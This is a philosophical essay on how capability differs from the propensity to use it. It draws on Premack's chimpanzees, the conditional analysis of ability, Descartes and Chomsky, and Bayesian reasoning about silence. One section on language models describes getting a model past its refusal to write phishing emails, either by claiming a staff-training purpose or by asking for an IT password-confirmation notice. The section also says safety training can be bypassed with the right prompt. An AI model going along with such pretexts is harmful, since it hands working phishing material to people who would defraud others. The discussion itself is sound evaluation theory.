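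Access seems to be distinct from both having a capability and being inclined to use it. It certainly differs from inclination, because the remedies are different. A reward may persuade an unwilling animal, but it won't help a willing one that cannot get at what it knows, whereas a hint or a better map might.

However, a lack of access can also be a lack of capability, depending on the capability in question. A rat that uses the width of a gap only for jumping is capable of jumping the gap but not of choosing a plank of the right length to bridge it, although it has stored the information it would need. So access is better described as a step between knowledge and capability. Chomsky's patient is an extreme case, since he still has his grammar but no access to it for speaking, understanding or thinking.

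Access could explain what embarrassed Premack, even though his chimpanzees used their knowledge whenever a trainer asked, because a question can be a reminder as well as a request. Many people can recite a poem only after someone gives them the first line, and they may never recite it unprompted even if they would enjoy it. Sarah's hat fits this explanation, because she made it only after the mirror had reminded her of hats. The stolen plastic words fit it less well, although having them in front of her may also have been a reminder.

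### The case for a built-in drive

Premack did not defend his definition, but the way children learn to talk gives it some support. Babies babble for months before they can say a word, and small children name things that nobody has asked about. Terrace quotes a 17-month-old called Allison, who said "cow" and "more cow" as she carried toy animals to a table. He thinks children enjoy naming for its own sake and want others to know what they have noticed. By contrast, an infant ape that notices an object hoots softly and tries to get hold of it.

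This interest in sharing attention doesn't seem to depend on a particular upbringing. Blind children cannot follow a parent's gaze, and Kaluli mothers in New Guinea do not gaze into their babies' eyes, but both groups of children learn to attend to and talk about things with other people. Children also need little encouragement to learn new nouns. In the experiments Terrace describes, they learned after a few examples and some mild praise, whereas apes needed many repetitions and a reward such as food.

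A capacity and a drive to exercise it plausibly evolve together. If a young animal can develop a capacity only through practice, it has to start practising before the capacity is useful, so it needs an urge to practise. The young of a species with such a capacity will therefore probably babble, play or do something similar, and if they do not, the species probably lacks the capacity. But this argument only makes the drive a cause and a sign of the capacity, whereas Premack claimed that the drive is part of it.

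A better argument for his claim is that the motive behind an act can determine what sort of act it is. Terrace describes an experiment by Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues with two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin. One knew which of six tools would open a container of food, and the other had the tools in the next room. The first asked for the tool by lighting up a symbol on a keyboard, the second passed it through a hole in the wall, and they could then share the food. They succeeded 92 per cent of the time when their keyboards worked and 10 per cent when the keyboards did not.

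Sherman and Austin clearly could use symbols to request what they wanted. But Terrace holds that the main function of names is to pass on information for its own sake. If he is right, it would be misleading to say that the chimpanzees could name things but had no interest in doing so, because the capability to name things would require an interest in telling others about them.

This argument works better for a child's first words than for adults. A man who tells people things only when he gets something in return can still name the objects in his kitchen. The line between requesting and informing is also not always clear. Austin once saw two attendants carry an unconscious chimpanzee past a window. He pressed the symbol for "scare", which he had learned as a way to ask for a game, and gestured towards the window. Terrace thinks Austin wanted comfort, but Austin also seems to have been telling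 his teacher what had frightened him.

### Abstention and loss of interest

A monk who has taken a vow of silence can still speak. Premack could reply that the monk also still has the disposition to speak but is holding it back, just as a glass packed in straw is still fragile even though it will survive a fall.

It is harder for Premack to explain a monk who, after 20 years, has lost all desire to talk and would stay silent even if the abbot released him from his vow. If the monastery caught fire, this monk could still shout for help in good French. Premack might say that he still has a disposition to speak when there is a strong enough reason. But Sarah had that kind of disposition too, because she answered when a trainer gave her a reason to. Premack must therefore either accept that this disposition is enough for competence, in which case he had no cause for embarrassment, or say that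 the monk has lost part of his competence in French, although he can speak it as well as ever.

Skills that fade without use do not seem to support Premack's view. People need practice to keep a skill, and interest matters because it is the usual reason they practise. A chess champion who gets bored with the game at 30 and never plays again will be much weaker at 50, but she is no weaker the day after she loses interest than the day before. If someone paid her to keep playing every day, she might stay strong for years without enjoying a single game.

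Since Premack said competence is only "in part" a disposition, he could accept that the bored champion has lost part of her competence and kept the rest. But losing that part doesn't change how well she plays. It affects only whether she plays, which the word "propensity" already covers.

### What "indigenous" restricts

Premack probably used "indigenous" to describe a disposition that belongs to an animal by nature. If so, his claim covers only unlearned capacities, and the chess champion is no objection to it, because nobody is born with an urge to play chess. The monk need not be an objection either if the disposition is a feature of the species, since human beings talk constantly even if a few of them stop. Premack's claim would then be that a species has a native competence only if its members normally tend to exercise it. This is more plausible than the same claim about individuals,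 and it suits a psychologist who wanted to compare species.

It also explains why Premack was embarrassed. He believed that training mainly disclosed capacities the chimpanzees already had. If so, one would expect the chimpanzees to have made some use of them before he arrived. Someone who thinks that training creates the ability has no such problem. In an interview on chomsky.info, Chomsky compares teaching signs to apes with teaching people to mimic the dance of bees. Nobody would be surprised if those people never danced again after the lessons ended. But *Meaning in great ape communication* (2015) notes that anyone who thinks apes naturally communicate as humans do has to explain why apes do not point things out to each other in the wild and rarely do so in captivity.

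This may be why Premack relied on the hat in his talk and mentioned the stolen words only when Bischof asked. No one had taught Sarah to turn a mouth into a hat, but her trainers had taught her the plastic words, so her use of them is weak evidence of what chimpanzees do by nature.

Another part of Premack's talk raises a difficulty even for the claim about species. He reported that rhesus monkeys and chinchillas hear a sharp boundary between the sounds "t" and "d", much as adult human speakers do. Chinchillas have no natural urge to sort human consonants. Premack concluded that the hearing ability needed for this had been "on the evolutionary shelf" for some time before humans used it for language. So a species can have a native capacity to do something its members never do of their own accord.

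Premack could answer that chinchillas use the same hearing all the time for other sounds. The natural disposition would then be to use the hearing in some way, and an animal can have that disposition without ever using its hearing for speech. Similarly, chimpanzees might use their representational capacity every day, to remember where food is or to deal with one another, without ever making a symbol.

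## Ability theorists: a capability is what a system would do if it tried

Premack counted the inclination to use a competence as part of the competence. Many philosophers agree that ability involves the will, but they treat trying as a condition. On their view, a woman can swim if she would swim if she tried, and how often she tries is a separate matter.

### Aristotle's doctor and Ryle's dog

In the *Metaphysics* (book Theta, chapter 5), Aristotle contrasted powers like fire's with powers that involve reason, such as a doctor's skill. Fire heats whatever is close enough to it. A doctor who knows how to cure a fever also knows what would make it worse, so she can use the same knowledge to heal or to harm. If her skill acted on every patient within reach, as fire does, it would heal and harm each patient at the same time, which is impossible. Aristotle concluded that desire or choice must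 determine which she does.

A doctor and a poisoner with the same training have the same knowledge but opposite aims, so neither aim can be part of what they share. This is a reason not to count inclinations as part of a skill, but it doesn't refute Premack, because it leaves open whether someone could have the knowledge without being inclined to use it either way.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated capacities from tendencies in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He suggested that saying a dog can howl at the moon means roughly that it isn't certain to stay quiet, while saying it tends to howl means that it is likely to. A tendency to howl therefore implies the capacity, but not the reverse. Ryle's account of "can" seems too broad, though. A beginner at darts is not certain to miss the bullseye, yet few people would say that she can hit it.

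### The conditional analysis

On a more demanding account, which philosophers call the conditional analysis, S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds the idea in David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that people are free when they move if they choose to and stay still if they choose to. Hume thought that everyone who isn't a prisoner in chains has this freedom.

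G. E. Moore's 1912 version also used the word "choose". Later philosophers preferred "try" because, as Kittle (2023) explains in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, people do many things without choosing to beforehand, and a choice can even get in the way of a highly skilled performance. These philosophers usually understand trying as doing, on purpose, whatever one thinks the action requires, rather than as a separate effort that comes before the action. A pianist who tries to play a Schubert sonata and succeeds has done one thing, which we can describe either as trying to play it or as playing it.

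The analysis explains why people can do things they almost certainly won't do. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, imagines a philosophy professor giving a talk. She is extremely unlikely to take off her shoes and leave the room, but she plainly can, because she would succeed if she tried.

Mandelkern also shows with numbers how ability differs from propensity. Ginger is standing on a basketball court and is 50% likely to take a shot. When she shoots, she scores 10% of the time. The chance that she will score is

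chance of trying × chance of success if she tries = 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%.

But if someone asks how likely it is that Ginger *can* make this shot, the natural answer is 10%. Making her less eager to shoot would lower the chance that she scores without changing that answer. Mandelkern's evidence is only his own intuitions and some informal polling. Still, the example makes clear that the conditional analysis doesn't count how likely she is to take the shot as part of her ability.

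### General and specific ability

A trained tennis player who has no racket and is miles from a court has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She gains the specific ability when she stands at the service line with a racket and a ball. The conditional analysis fits specific ability more easily, since she would fail if she tried to serve without a racket. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, cover general ability by asking what would happen in a suitable proportion of normal situations.

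The distinction between general and specific abilities helps with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which a good golfer misses an easy putt. He tried and failed, so the simple analysis implies that he couldn't make the putt, though most people would say that he could. A defender can reply that he lacked the specific ability on that occasion but kept the general one. Romy Jaster's "success view" allows for some failures in its definition of ability. In simplified form, the view is that people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Situations without that intention don't count, so a golfer who retires doesn't immediately lose the ability.

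Sleep is a harder case for the conditional analysis. If the sleeping footballer from the debate between Chomsky and Kenny tried to play, he would have to be awake, and then he would play well. The analysis therefore implies that he can play even now. This is right about his general ability but wrong about his specific ability, since he can't play while he is asleep.

The same reasoning gives a worse result for a man in a coma. Mandelkern and colleagues judge that such a man, Len, cannot take a walk. But Len would have to be awake to try, and then he would succeed. Imagining him trying means imagining away the coma, which is what stops him from walking. If Chomsky's brain-injured patient can still try to speak, however, he would try and fail. The conditional analysis would then favour Chomsky over Kenny, who replied that the patient had kept the capacity to speak English.

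### The lucky throw

Mandelkern and colleagues also describe Susie, a small child who wants to take her parent's turn at darts and says she can hit the bullseye. She might hit it, since nothing about her or the dartboard makes this impossible. But it isn't clearly true that she would hit it if she tried, so on the conditional analysis it isn't clearly true that she can.

Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, finds compelling the argument that a terrible darts player who hit the bullseye on a throw was able to hit it on that throw. Kenny disagreed. He said that he couldn't spell "seize", because he never knew whether the "e" came first, and that guessing right half the time didn't mean he could. Several more recent philosophers have agreed that an ability requires some control over the result.

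Mandelkern once endorsed the idea that ability requires control and now argues against it. Suppose Susie hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws. If ability required control, we could be certain that she won't be able to hit it with her next throw. Yet it seems more accurate to say that there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to.

Both sides of the dispute about single throws can deny that Susie can hit bullseyes in general, and people who ask about a capability usually want to know about this general ability. Repetition doesn't turn luck into ability either. Susie has about a 63% chance of hitting at least one bullseye in a thousand throws, but she would still be a bad player. AI researchers use the term pass@k for this kind of figure, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

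### The man who cannot try

Keith Lehrer published the best-known objection to the conditional analysis in 1968. In his example, a man whom later writers call Larry is offered a bowl of red sweets. His hands work normally, but he has a pathological aversion to the sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood.

1. If Larry tried to take a red sweet, he would take one.
2. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he can take one.
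3. Because of his aversion, Larry cannot try to take one.
4. He cannot take one without trying to.
5. Therefore he cannot take one, and the conditional analysis is false.

The objection only needs a case in which the whole difficulty lies in starting. It therefore survives even if the first step is wrong about Larry, who might snatch his hand back at the last moment. Another possible reply is that the conditional analysis describes physical ability and that Larry lacks only psychological ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the ordinary notion of ability includes both. The distinction is still useful, even if it doesn't save the analysis, because a doctor testing Larry's grip needs to know only about his physical ability, while a friend who wants him to hand round sweets at a party also needs to know about his aversion.

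In 1967, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm added the further condition that something is directly in a person's power only if nothing is causally sufficient to prevent them from trying. This excludes Larry, but it could exclude nearly everyone else. If everything people do has sufficient causes, a pianist who is reading a novel because she prefers it to practising has a sufficient cause for not trying to play. Chisholm's condition would then imply that she can't play at that moment, although she is sitting next to the piano.

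Others have replaced the condition with a disposition. On Michael Fara's account, people have an ability when they are disposed to succeed if they try. This helps when something outside a person interferes, since a bound swimmer is still disposed to swim, just as a glass in packaging is still fragile. Whether it helps with Larry is less clear, since he seems disposed to pick up a red sweet whenever he tries. Vetter and Jaster argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that such accounts share some of the conditional analysis's problems.

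### A repair, and what it leaves unexplained

Mandelkern and colleagues still define ability by what a person would do if they tried, but the person need not try to do X itself. On their account, S can do X if there is some "practically available" action such that S would do X if S tried to do that action.

Mandelkern illustrates the repair's advantage with Mirabel, a dart player who sees left and right reversed without knowing it. If she tries to hit the left side of the board, she hits the right side. The simple analysis implies that she can't hit the left side, but she can, by aiming right. The repair also explains how a man can breathe normally for five minutes by trying to do something else, such as work on a paper, even though he would breathe oddly if he tried to breathe normally.

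The word "available" limits which actions count. Suppose Lizzie is in a falling plane, and one of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot, but she doesn't know which. She can press any of them, yet she would mislead the crew by saying she could turn on the autopilot. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore propose that an action is normally available only if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way to reach the goal, which requires knowing that it is one. Someone who knew that the seventh button was the right one could still truthfully say that Lizzie can turn on the autopilot if she presses it. In Larry's case, they say, he couldn't reasonably decide to take a red sweet, so that action isn't available and he can't do it.

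Kittle argues that the repair doesn't escape Lehrer's objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the repair doesn't explain why taking a sweet is available to other people but not to Larry. If the answer is that they can bring themselves to take one and he can't, then the account uses "can" to explain "can". Mandelkern and colleagues accept that the account may be circular, but reply that they wanted to clarify what "can" means, not to reduce it to something else.

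Their appeal to what is reasonable is also doubtful. Suppose Larry has swallowed poison and the red sweets contain the antidote. It would be reasonable for him to decide to take one, and he knows this, but his aversion may still stop him. Availability must therefore depend on whether he could act on the decision as well as whether the decision is reasonable.

Another of their examples shows that "can" sometimes does depend on inclination. John turns down a dinner invitation by saying he can't come because he is going to a film. He would get to the dinner if he tried, but Mandelkern and colleagues treat it as unavailable to him because he has other plans. The friend who invited him may answer, "Of course you can, just skip the film." She uses "can" in a sense that ignores his plans, and an examiner who wants to know what someone is capable of needs that sense too.

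### What counts as trying for a machine

In 2024 the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning models, with language models as their main example. On their account, a model can do something if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. They reject the view, which they think most engineers hold, that a model has a capability if it reliably gives the right answers in some setting. Their counterexample is Kevin, who correctly sorts a collection of vases into Ming originals and forgeries. If he does so only because he has seen these vases with their labels before, he can recognise the vases but may not be able to detect a forgery.

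Ability theorists count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task. This doesn't assume that models have wishes. An evaluator can check for an attempt by seeing whether the output changes when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the question changes in a way that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 when an evaluator asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when the evaluator writes "plus" for "+". If the model were following an instruction to answer 57 to everything, it would still answer 57 after 23 became 24, and the evaluator would know that it had not been adding.

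A model can try to add and still fail. If its answers were always one too low, it would pass the test for trying to add but get every sum wrong. Harding and Sharadin admit that the test is rough. It can't distinguish two capabilities that always lead to the same behaviour, and in a task such as translation almost any change to the wording matters. They think researchers will sometimes have to look at the computation inside the model.

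Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training. Together these assign a score to each possible next piece of text. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing text from the scores, any hidden instructions from the developer, and filters that block certain outputs. An evaluator may vary all of these to find out what the model can do in general. To find out what it can do in a particular product, the evaluator holds fixed whatever the user can't change, which is often everything but the prompt. If a product had a perfect filter against hate speech, the model would still have the general ability to produce hate speech, but not the specific ability to produce it in that product.

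Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend comparing models under the conditions in which each does best. Giving every model the same prompts, as the HELM project did in 2022, may seem fairer, but a prompt that suits one model may hinder another. A model that copies the answer out of a helpful prompt still doesn't demonstrate the capability, because it isn't trying to do the task.

Counting only attempts can distort a comparison in another way. Suppose one model attempts ten questions out of a thousand and gets nine right, while another attempts all thousand and gets 850 right. The first succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the second in 85%, but the first may have attempted only the ten easiest questions. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts. Comparing the models on the questions both attempted would be better, though a result from ten questions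 would mean little. So even if a capability doesn't include the propensity to use it, an evaluator needs to know how often the model tries.

### A model that always declines

A model might decline every request for a phishing email, a message that tricks someone into giving away a password. It gives the same polite refusal whether the user wants the email to appear to come from a bank or a tax office. Under Harding and Sharadin's test, these refusals aren't attempts, because the output stays the same when a detail that matters to the task changes. On their account, an evaluator who collects a hundred such refusals discards them all and has learned nothing yet about whether the model can write the email, whereas a simple score would record a hundred failures.

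Suppose the background conditions change, and the model writes convincing emails when the user says that they are for a staff training course. Harding and Sharadin would conclude that it had the capability all along but had not been trying. They take the same view of the training that makes models harmless, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. They think this training makes the model try less often but, for most tasks, does not affect what happens when it does try. As evidence, they point out that the training changes the model relatively little and that users can get round it with the right prompt.

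Under Mandelkern and colleagues' repair, the model would have the capability in a further case. Suppose it declines even the training-course request, but readily writes a notice from an IT department that asks staff to confirm their passwords by replying. By the behavioural test, it was trying to write an office notice, but the notice becomes a phishing email as soon as a thief sends it. The model is like Mirabel, who hits the left side of the board by aiming at the right. Someone who worries about misuse should count the model as having the capability.

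Finally, suppose that no prompt or other change in the background conditions ever gets the model to try. Harding and Sharadin regard this case as hypothetical for now, but think we would want to say that training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would write a phishing email if it tried, which is Larry's problem again. They aren't sure, though, that there is a definite answer to what such a model would do if it tried.

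Harding and Sharadin themselves identify a model by its parameters and architecture, which gives a reason for this doubt. If this model doesn't try in any conditions, a model that does try must differ in parameters or architecture, and so would be a different model. An evaluator who trains the model further and then gets it to write a phishing email has therefore, strictly speaking, tested a new model. Harding and Sharadin do allow that if very little training was enough, this is indirect evidence that the old model had the ability.

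To deal with the model that never tries, they suggest borrowing the notion of practical availability. For a model that produces only text, they say, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. This would make propensity part of capability, which goes too far. Sylvia is very unlikely to take off her shoes and walk out of her own talk, but we wouldn't say this makes her less able to. Similarly, a model that writes a phishing email in response to only one request in 10,000, but writes it well whenever it tries, can write phishing emails.

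An inability to try is different from a low propensity. A woman who merely dislikes red sweets might never eat one, but she would for £100 or to save her life, whereas nothing would get Larry to take one. If a capability requires that something could get its owner to try, then it includes a very weak propensity, which implies nothing about how often or how readily the owner acts. Premack's chimpanzees had this weak propensity, since they used their symbols when asked.

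## Descartes and the inference from disuse to incapacity

Even if a capability includes no tendency to use it, someone who never sees it used may reasonably doubt that it exists. René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, went further and argued that animals do not think because they never talk. His argument is about evidence, since he regarded talking as a sign of thought and never claimed that it was part of thinking.

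### The two tests

In Part V of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and gave speech as one of two ways to tell them from real people. He granted that a machine could be made to utter words, and even to respond to touch with a fitting word. But he thought no machine could arrange its words in varied ways to answer whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can.

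The other test was action. A machine might do some things better than any person, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others. Descartes wrote that reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action. He called it "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough of these arrangements to cope with everything in life. That phrase was weaker then than it sounds now, because moral certainty meant certainty good enough for practical purposes, as the glossary to *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013) explains.

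Both tests look for range. One apt reply proves little, because a builder could have foreseen the remark that prompted it.

Descartes then turned to animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, but they don't show that they are thinking what they say, while people who are born deaf and do not speak usually invent signs to make themselves understood. He concluded that animals don't use language because they lack reason rather than any organ of speech.

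Descartes also claimed that speech requires very little reason, and his conclusion that animals have none at all depends on this. If speech required a great deal of reason, their silence would show only that they have less than that amount.

### Why a thinking animal would speak

In a letter of 23 November 1646 to the Marquess of Newcastle, Descartes answered the objection that animals might have thoughts without expressing them. He wrote that dogs and some other animals express passions to us, such as anger, fear and hunger, and that they would express their thoughts too if they had any.

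This premise is a claim about propensity, namely that a creature that thinks and already makes some of its inner states known will also tend to make its thoughts known. Without it, the silence of animals would be compatible with any amount of private thinking.

Descartes's theory of the passions makes the premise hard to accept. He held that the body's machinery, not the soul, produces the movements that accompany passions. If so, a dog's whine when it is hungry shows neither a wish to communicate nor a means of communicating anything else. Similarly, a person's blush reveals embarrassment, but she can't use it to tell a friend that the train is late. Some modern evidence suggests that chimpanzees are in a similar position. Berwick and Chomsky, in *The Biolinguistic Program*, cite Jane Goodall, who watched wild chimpanzees for decades and judged that they find it almost impossible to make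 a sound without the emotion that goes with it. If she is right, a chimpanzee that noticed something interesting but felt calm about it would stay quiet, whatever it was thinking.

Descartes could reply that deaf people invent signs, which shows that a thinking creature without one means of expression may create another. But these people live among others who want to understand them, and they belong to a species whose members constantly tell each other things. Their invention of signs is good evidence of what a thinking human would do, though it is less clear that a thinking dog would make the same effort.

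Later in the letter to Newcastle, Descartes considered a weaker objection, which concedes that no animal does anything that proves it thinks, but holds that animals' organs are much like ours, so some thought might go with them, though of a far less perfect kind. Descartes said his only reply was that such animals would need immortal souls like ours. There was no reason to believe this of some animals without believing it of all, and oysters and sponges were too imperfect for it to be credible.

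This reply doesn't depend on anything animals do or fail to do, so it makes thought in animals unlikely before anyone has observed one. The inference from dogs to oysters is also too quick. The opponent credited animals with thought because their organs resemble ours, and a dog's organs resemble ours far more than an oyster's do.

### More's dogs and babies

The English philosopher Henry More admired Descartes but hated this doctrine. Cohen (1936), in *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine*, translates the letters in which they argued about it. More wrote in December 1648 that a parrot that repeats a word to get food must at least know that it wants the food. He also described a dog that steals food and then slinks away with its head down, as if it knew it had done wrong.

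Descartes replied in February 1649 that he could easily explain whatever animals do for food, sex or fear by the arrangement of their bodies. In a convulsion, he said, the human body moves by itself, often more violently and in more ways than when the will directs it. Although he was certain that nobody could prove that animals think, he didn't believe that anyone could prove that they don't, because the human mind cannot reach into an animal's inmost being. He said only that it seemed most probable to him that they don't think, and his most important reason was that they lack language.

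The absence of speech is therefore weaker evidence than its presence. Descartes called language the one certain sign of hidden thought, so real speech would prove that a creature thought. If a creature did not speak, he could say only that it probably did not think.

More objected in March that dogs nod with their tails as people do with their heads, and that a dog will touch its master's elbow with a paw when he has forgotten to feed it. Descartes answered that these are only movements that accompany passions. This is plausible for the tail but harder to accept for the paw, because the dog touches the one person who can help, and does so when he has forgotten. Still, the dog is asking for food, and Descartes had already said that animals make their hunger known.

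More's best point was that babies don't speak for many months, though they cry, laugh and get angry, and yet Descartes believed they had rational souls. Descartes replied in April that he wouldn't credit babies with minds either unless he saw that they had the same nature as adults, but that animals never reach an age at which they show any certain sign of thought.

The reply is fair, because nobody expects a baby to talk, so we can infer almost nothing from its silence and a good deal from what we know about adults. But it changes the argument, which now rests on the fact that no dog has ever grown up to speak, rather than on the silence of one dog. That fact is strong evidence only if some dogs, or some cleverer animals, have had a real chance to learn.

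### La Mettrie's pupil

A century later, the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie proposed giving an ape that chance. According to *How Animals Communicate*, he suggested in *L'Homme machine* (1748) choosing the ape with the most intelligent face and sending it to school under Amman, who had written books on teaching deaf people to sign, spell with their fingers and read lips. La Mettrie never carried out the plan, but he said it would surprise him if speech were absolutely impossible for an ape.

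La Mettrie used one of Descartes's own examples, deaf people, against him. Amman's methods taught deaf people to speak, so anyone who had inferred from their silence that they could not learn would have been wrong. The same might be true of apes. Descartes could have replied that deaf people usually invented signs without a teacher and no ape had done so. But an ape that would never invent a language might still be able to learn one, and La Mettrie claimed only that it could learn.

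In 1925 the American psychologist Robert Yerkes gave another reason to think that speech was the wrong thing to look for. He suspected that great apes had plenty to talk about but no gift for using sounds to say it, and that people might teach them to communicate with their fingers instead. Researchers eventually tried this after chimpanzees in human homes had learned, at best, a handful of hoarse words.

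*How Animals Communicate* argues that Chomsky and other linguists drew the wrong lesson from those failures. They reasoned from "negative evidence", as though whatever nobody observes does not exist. This is a good objection to one inference, that chimpanzees cannot learn a language because they do not speak. If chimpanzees have little control over their voices, their failure to speak is poor evidence about whether they could learn a language in some other form.

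The objection does not hold as a general rule, however. If a supposed pianist has a grand piano at home but goes years without playing it, that is good evidence that she can't play. The silence of apes could also be good evidence that they lack the capacity for language, if we would be likely to notice that capacity in them. Chomsky later gave a reason to think we would, although he reached it through Descartes's observations about people.

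### Chomsky's use of the Cartesians

In *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), Chomsky collected what Descartes and his followers had noticed about ordinary language use. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, sets out the three features Chomsky took from them. Ordinary language use is not controlled by stimuli, so a situation may prompt a remark but does not cause it. It is unbounded, because speakers can produce new sentences without limit. It is also appropriate, in that other people recognise a remark as fitting and might have said something similar themselves.

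All three have to be present at once. A machine that printed words at random could produce endless strings that no stimulus controlled, but nearly all would be nonsense. A monkey's alarm call at the sight of a leopard is highly appropriate, but the leopard triggers the call. A shop assistant with ten polite phrases might choose among them freely and appropriately but would still have only ten things to say.

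Descartes treated varied and fitting speech as a test of whether another body had a mind. Géraud de Cordemoy, who developed the test in 1668, said he would be unreasonable to doubt that a creature was like him if its signs gave him new ideas connected with those he already had. Chomsky used the same observations to ask what makes this kind of speech possible. He thought that science might never explain why a person says one thing when many others would have been just as fitting.

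Chomsky therefore divided the problem so that linguists could study competence, the system that lets a speaker form endless sentences, and leave aside how people choose what to say. On Carchidi's account, people's freedom in how they use language is one of the main reasons Chomsky distinguished competence from performance.

Language models have renewed interest in Descartes's first test. A chatbot arranges its words in varied ways and usually answers what the user has said, which seems to be all the test demands. But Carchidi denies that these models are language users in the Cartesian sense. Descartes spoke of using words to "declare" our thoughts, and Carchidi takes this to mean that a machine must express thoughts of its own volition. On that reading, the test measures a propensity as well as a capability, and a machine that replied perfectly but only when addressed might fail. However,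 Descartes's example of something a machine could not do was replying to what is said to it, and a shy guest who speaks only when spoken to still gives every sign of having a mind.

### If humans could fly

In *On the Myth of Ape Language*, Chomsky and Cucchiaro discuss what would follow if the signing chimpanzee Nim had really learned a language. Chomsky said this would have created a biological problem. Language has surely contributed a great deal to humans' biological success, he argued, so if apes have the same capacity, why haven't they used it? He compared this to humans being able to fly but not knowing it until a trainer taught them. He called this "not inconceivable", so he was talking about what is likely, as Descartes was in his letter to More.

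Cucchiaro also asked Chomsky about the claim that apes sign about as well as children who are just starting to learn. Chomsky replied that one might as well say that Olympic high jumpers fly better than newly hatched birds. A chick's flapping is the beginning of flight because the chick will grow up to fly, whereas an athlete's two-metre jump is not. Descartes had said much the same about babies and animals.

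The flight argument improves on the letter to Newcastle, which assumes that a thinking animal would want to tell others its thoughts. The flight argument requires only that animals with language would find it useful enough to use, and that the results would be visible.

The inference is also consistent with Chomsky's view that competence does not include use, because he treats disuse only as evidence of incapacity. The silence of his brain-injured patient does not show a loss of English, because the injury would silence him whether or not he still knew the language. Healthy apes have no such injury, and whole populations have lived for a very long time without showing any language.

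Berwick and Chomsky's account of how language began complicates this argument. They propose that language started as a means of thought, perhaps 75,000 years ago, when a small mutation allowed one person to combine concepts into structured expressions. Our ancestors connected this inner language to speech only later. If this is right, there was a time when some people had the core of human language but did not talk. An observer who applied Descartes's test to them would have wrongly concluded that they had no language.

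Chomsky can reply that these people did use their language, because it helped them to plan and to interpret the world. This reply saves the flight argument, but the argument then needs evidence that apes don't plan or reason in the ways an inner language would allow, which is much harder to observe than whether they talk. Berwick and Chomsky also cite the anthropologist Ian Tattersall, who reports that our ancestors had a vocal tract fit for articulate speech more than half a million years before there is any sign that they spoke. During that time they presumably used it for breathing, swallowing and calling, but they did not use it for speech.

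Mathematics is a closer parallel, because here the unused capacity belongs to the mind. According to Berwick and Chomsky, the human language faculty has hardly changed since our ancestors left Africa about 50,000 years ago. They say a baby from a Stone Age tribe in the Amazon who grew up in Boston would match other children there in language and in "other cognitive functions". Such a child could presumably learn algebra. If people were already like this 50,000 years ago, they could have learned algebra tens of thousands of years before anyone did. A visitor to one of their camps who asked "If they have this capacity, why haven't they used it?" and concluded that they lacked it would have been wrong. Most people today still need a teacher to find out that they can solve an equation.

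People may have left their capacity for algebra unused because they lacked the opportunity, since algebra depends on notation and on the work of many earlier generations. Or the capacity may be a by-product of abilities that people use every day for other things. A defender of ape language can give either explanation too. Apes have nobody to hand down a vocabulary to them, and whatever allows them to learn symbols may have some other use in the wild.

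The remaining difference is how soon the capacity would be useful. A hunter gains little from being able to factorise a quadratic, but Berwick and Chomsky think that even the first person with an inner language would have benefited at once. If that is right, long disuse is much better evidence against language in apes than it would have been against mathematics in early humans. Disuse is weaker evidence against a capacity for a few dozen learned symbols, which might be useless to an ape until other apes had learned them too.

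### The inference in numbers

How far silence should lower our confidence depends mainly on the chance that a capable animal would have been silent anyway. Suppose an observer starts with some probability *p* that a species is capable of language. A capable species stays silent with probability *q*, and an incapable one is always silent. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

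probability of capability after silence = *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

To illustrate the formula, suppose that 100 of 200 species are capable, so the odds are even. If capable species stay silent with probability 0.1, 10 of them are silent, along with all 100 incapable ones. Only 10 of the 110 silent species are capable, so silence lowers the probability that a species is capable from 0.5 to about 0.09. But if capable species stay silent with probability 0.8, 80 of the 180 silent species are capable, and the probability falls only to about 0.44.

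Descartes and Chomsky both need *q*, the probability that a creature with language would stay silent, to be low. Descartes's reasons were that speech takes little intelligence and that animals already express their passions. Chomsky's reason is that language is too useful to go unused. If an animal has no interest in telling others what it knows, or no means of doing so, *q* is high and its silence is only weak evidence that it lacks language. For Chomsky's injured patient *q* is 1, so his silence doesn't change the probability that he has language.

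A successful test can outweigh a good deal of silence. Suppose that a test has a hit rate of 0.9, so that capable animals pass it nine times in ten, and a false alarm rate of 0.05, so that incapable animals pass it one time in 20. Among the 110 silent species in the first case, 9 of the 10 capable ones would pass, and so would 5 of the 100 incapable ones. A species that passed would therefore be capable with probability 9/14, or about 0.64. The same calculation gives these results for other values of *q*, always starting from even odds:

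| Chance that a capable species stays silent | Probability of capability after silence | After silence and one passed test | After silence and one failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

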